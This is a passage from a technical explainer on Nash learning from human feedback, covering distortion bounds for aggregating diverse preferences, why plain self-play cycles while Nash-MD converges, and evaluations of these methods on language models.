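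Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. GLHF's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Both averages are far below the worst case for a large η, although choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than choosing among a language model's answers.

They also prove a sharper bound that helps to explain such results. It depends on the gap between the average utility people would get from their individual favourites and the average they would get from the best shared lottery. With unlimited data at η = 4.6, the policy's average utility falls short of the best lottery's by at most 1.34 times this gap. The loss therefore disappears when everyone in a group has the same favourite and the KL constraint allows the model to give it. Treating the whole population as one group gives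 the same bound for NLHF.

### How much depends on the assumed link

D(η) is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope up to a gap of 1. This ratio would be 1 for a straight line and is larger for a steeper curve. If people always choose the response they value more, so that there is no noise, the bound becomes infinite. In that case, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even the best randomised rule has a distortion that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of responses. A language model has so many possible responses that such a guarantee would be worthless.

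Some departures from the model do not affect NLHF. If annotators pressed the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the pair, every share would move towards one half by the same proportion. NLHF's policy and bound would stay the same, but such mistakes can badly distort Kim and colleagues' proportional policy.

It matters more if sharpness varies between people, because someone who chooses carefully then has more influence than someone who answers almost at random, even if they care equally. The measure also assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that zero utility has a meaning. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, even the worst policy would have a ratio of at most 2. Seriously harmful responses should arguably have negative utilities, which the model does not allow.

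More informative feedback can remove the lower bound on distortion. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that also recording how long each person takes to choose reduces distortion to 1. This result requires a model that links decision times to utilities, so it replaces one assumption about how people choose with a more detailed one.

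## Can these lotteries be trained into a language model?

The welfare bound for Nash learning and the guarantees about Condorcet winners and the Smith set apply to the exact equilibrium policy. A short calculation finds this policy when there are three responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses to list. Developers can only move towards the equilibrium by training on samples. Typically, they compare the model's responses with others from the same model or a variant of it, using a second model to predict which response people would prefer.

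Researchers have proved that idealised forms of this training reach the equilibrium, and one method has worked in practice for a choice among three colours. The evaluations described below use longer texts and measure how often a trained model wins, so they do not show whether its answers follow the intended lottery.

### Learning the preference function

Munos and colleagues trained a language model as their preference model, using 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. It reads a text and two summaries of it, then outputs the probability that people prefer the first summary. On test data, it agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

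Annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model must generalise to new responses and prompts, and from the sampled annotators to all users. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* adds that convergence theory usually ignores the cost of learning people's preferences, although developers must pay for every query.

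### The game with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues define the model's payoff against a rival as

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The last term credits the model with the rival's penalty, so the two players' payoffs still add up to 1. The equilibrium formula given earlier can be rewritten as

τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = P(y ≻ π) + constant.

Only one policy can satisfy this equation. Suppose that π and ρ both do. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y), and add up over all responses:

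τ · [KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π)] = P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ).

The right side is 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π and ρ are the same policy. The proof by Munos and colleagues uses the same cancellation. The cancellation requires P(π ≻ ρ) and P(ρ ≻ π) to add up to 1, which some trained preference models do not ensure.

### Why plain self-play goes round in circles

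The simplest form of self-play has no penalty. Each update multiplies the probability of every response y by exp(η · P(y ≻ π)), where π is the current policy and η sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose η is 10 and a model starts by giving the three responses of the 40/30/30 population equally often.

1. Against the even mixture, y1 wins 53% of the time, y2 50% and y3 47%. The new probabilities are 45%, 32% and 23%.
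2. Against this policy, y1 wins 54% of the time, y2 46% and y3 48%. The probabilities become 63%, 19% and 18%.
3. The model now gives y1 so often that y3, which beats y1, has the highest win rate. The probabilities become 72%, 7% and 21%, and y3 has begun to recover.

The table shows further steps of the process and compares them with Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues propose, using τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. The percentages are for y1, y2 and y3.

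| Updates | Self-play without a penalty | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 45%, 32%, 23% | 45%, 32%, 23% |
| 2 | 63%, 19%, 18% | 46%, 30%, 24% |
| 3 | 72%, 7%, 21% | 47%, 28%, 25% |
| 5 | 43%, 1%, 56% | 46%, 27%, 27% |
| 7 | 10%, 4%, 86% | 46%, 26%, 28% |
| 10 | 3%, 87%, 10% | 45%, 26%, 29% |
| Equilibrium | 40%, 20%, 40% | 43%, 27%, 31% |

Plain self-play chases whichever response beats the current favourite, so it passes from y1 to y3 to y2 and would then return to y1. It also moves steadily further from the equilibrium. If π* is the maximal lottery, one update changes KL(π* ‖ π) by

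log Σ π(y) exp(η · [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2]).

The terms in square brackets average zero under π, because π ties with itself. The exponential function is convex, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm is never negative. The spiral is slower with smaller steps, but it still never turns inwards.

### The average policy and the final policy

The average of the starting policy and the ten that follow is 33%, 24% and 44%, which is fairly close to the maximal lottery even though the final policy gives y2 87% of the time. Many guarantees for self-play concern this average. If no single response would have won more than 51% of the time, on average, against the policies used during training, then no response wins more than 51% of the time against an equal mixture of them. The mixture is therefore almost unbeaten. Algorithms that shrink this margin above 50% to zero are called no-regret algorithms.

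To use the average, developers would have to store every policy and draw one for each request. Munos and colleagues consider this too expensive for large language models, so they designed Nash-MD to make the final policy converge. Each update has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture.
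3. Multiply each response's probability in the mixture by exp(η × its win rate), and rescale.

The first step pulls the policy back towards the reference, which damps the spiral. The step size also shrinks with each update, following η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), where t starts at 0. In the example, the reference policy's weight in the mixture is therefore 1 at the first update, 2/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third.

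Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the penalised game and the current policy is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

This bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, which matters for language models. The guarantee for a related algorithm by Shani and colleagues weakens as the reference policy's least likely response becomes less likely, and a language model gives some texts extremely low probability.

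However, the bound weakens quickly as τ shrinks. Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. Actual progress can be much faster. In the example, the divergence is about 0.001 after ten updates, when the bound is still 73. But the bound gives no guarantee in the limit that Liu and colleagues study, where τ approaches zero.

Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, reach the equilibrium without a penalty by using an optimistic version of self-play. It adjusts each update for the latest change in the win rates, which partly corrects for the rotation in advance. After an initial phase, the final policy's error shrinks by a constant factor per update. Their theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. The 40/30/30 population has one, but a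 language model's responses almost certainly do not, because a single response outside the Smith set would rule it out.

| Method | What converges | Equilibrium reached | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret self-play | Average of all policies | Without a penalty | Suitable step sizes |
| Nash-MD | Final policy | With a KL penalty | Exact updates |
| Optimistic self-play | Final policy | Without a penalty | An equilibrium that includes every response |

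These results all concern two-player games. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies a version with more players and reports that no general theorem shows that no-regret self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in that setting.

### From the algorithm to generated text

The version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues applied to language models differs from the one in their theorem. The theorem mixes the probabilities of complete responses, but a language model generates one token at a time, so the practical version mixes the two models' predictions at each token. This generally gives a different distribution, and Munos and colleagues leave open how different it is. The practical version also takes one gradient step instead of solving the full optimisation problem that the theorem requires.

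Developers can set the reference policy's share of the mixture separately. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), a share of 0 gives ordinary self-play and a share of 1 gives training against a fixed opponent.

Munos and colleagues compared these options on summarising texts. They trained each model for 10,000 steps with τ = 0.008 and judged the results with Google's PaLM 2, which had not supplied the training signal. The model trained with a share of 0.125 did best, beating ordinary self-play 59% of the time and an RLHF model 60%. A model trained only against the fixed reference policy beat that policy 94% of the time but the RLHF model only 15%, which suggests that it had learned to exploit one opponent.

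They caution that the test does not show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models of preference. The test also did not measure how varied the summaries were or whether they reflected different people's tastes.

A system could also avoid this training by sampling several responses to each user's prompt and solving the game among them. Ten responses require only 45 comparisons, but the result depends on which responses the original model produces. If the model produced y3 only 5% of the time, ten samples would contain no y3 in 60% of cases. The samples would then usually contain only y1 and y2, and the system would always choose y1, although a majority prefers y3 to y1.

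### What the colour experiment tested

Maura-Rivero and colleagues test more directly whether training can produce a lottery, in an experiment where Gemma 2 2B names a favourite colour. In each round, the model generates several answers. Each answer's reward is the average share of people who prefer it to the other answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the model. The published procedure returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, so it relies on the average policy converging.

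Maura-Rivero and colleagues also ran the five-labeller test without green, which everyone had ranked below red. With only red and blue available, both methods chose blue, the majority's first choice. RLHF therefore chose red in the three-colour test only because green was also an option.

This setting avoids the main obstacles to training on open-ended text. There were only three valid answers, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues could calculate the share for each pair directly from the 2,048 simulated comparisons (about 680 per pair), without needing a preference model that generalises to unseen text.

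The evenly split cycle also could not show the circling problem clearly. If the model starts with equal probabilities, every colour wins half the time, so plain self-play doesn't change the probabilities.

### Evaluations on larger models

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) adapts Nash learning to large batches of generated responses. In experiments run in 2024, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues independently reimplemented its practical version and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's 7B model (*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, 2026). In each of three rounds, the model wrote five responses to each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored these and its own answer from 0 to 6, and the model then trained with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses.

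The win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length, rose from 32% to 45% for the Llama model and from 7% to 18% for the Mistral model. These gains say little about lotteries, for three reasons that follow from the design:

- GPT-4o gave each response a single score. Scores cannot form a cycle, so the training pairs for a prompt could not contain one either.
- DPO treated the better response in each pair as the winner, without using the share of people who would prefer it. A 60/40 split and a unanimous preference would have had the same label.
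- During the evaluation, the models answered at a temperature of 0.001. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at this setting it nearly always picks the most likely one. Even a perfectly trained lottery would have appeared to give a single answer.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cyclic preferences, measure the diversity of the sampled responses or collect human judgements. They also did not evaluate the mixture of policies that the convergence theorem applies to.

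GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so the models may have improved partly by becoming more like GPT-4o. In a separate set of runs, the Llama model's win rate was about seven percentage points lower when the training data didn't include GPT-4o's answers. Responses also grew longer, from about 1,400 to 7,500 characters for the Mistral model. Each result comes from one training run.

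A high win rate doesn't require Nash learning. Tsai and colleagues cite a result of 44.7% on the same benchmark's public leaderboard for SimPO, which assumes a single reward, and 42.6% for INPO, a Nash method. The two started from different versions of Llama 3 8B, so the figures don't show which method is better.

Google DeepMind researchers developed Nash-MD and ran the colour experiment. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024) extended Nash-MD to multi-turn interactions, and the extended method matched ordinary reinforcement learning in a test where an explicit reward existed. These results do not establish that Google uses the method to train its released models.

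### Where the theorems stop applying

Errors in the preference model can change the lottery, because its probabilities depend on the exact majority margins. Suppose the model predicts that 55% of the 40/30/30 population prefers y3 to y1, when the true figure is 60%. The maximal lottery over y1, y2 and y3 then changes from 40%, 20% and 40% to 44%, 11% and 44%, which nearly halves y2's probability.

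Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call a narrow majority that might be noise a "fragile consensus". They look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate over all rival policies and all preference functions close to the estimate. Suppose an estimated 51% of people prefer y1 to y2, but the true share could be anywhere from 49% to 53%. Without a KL penalty, ordinary Nash learning always gives y1, while the robust policy gives y1 75% of the time and y2 25%. The robust policy still gives the minority's response because the developer is unsure which response the majority prefers, so better data would lead it to drop that response.

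Ahmed and colleagues prove that the average policy converges for a simplified version of this problem. In tests on summarisation, AI judges preferred their method to Nash-MD in five of six settings. These tests again measured wins, not whether each response appears in the right proportion.

Nash learning finds the equilibrium for whatever preferences the labels contain. If all the labels came from one AI judge that always ranked y1 first, y2 second and y3 third, y1 would win every comparison and the trained model would always give y1. Self-play cannot recover disagreement in the population that the labels leave out, so developers would need a judge trained to predict what share of people prefer each response.

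Raising the penalty strength τ gives Nash-MD a stronger convergence guarantee but moves its target away from the maximal lottery, to which Liu and colleagues' results apply.

Stopping training early can make a model look more diverse than it would be at equilibrium. In the 51/49 case without a penalty, Nash learning should eventually always give y1. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 10, plain self-play gives y1 only 57% of the time after three updates and takes about 30 updates to reach 95%. A developer who stopped after three would see a model that seems to respect both sides, but further training would remove the minority's answer.
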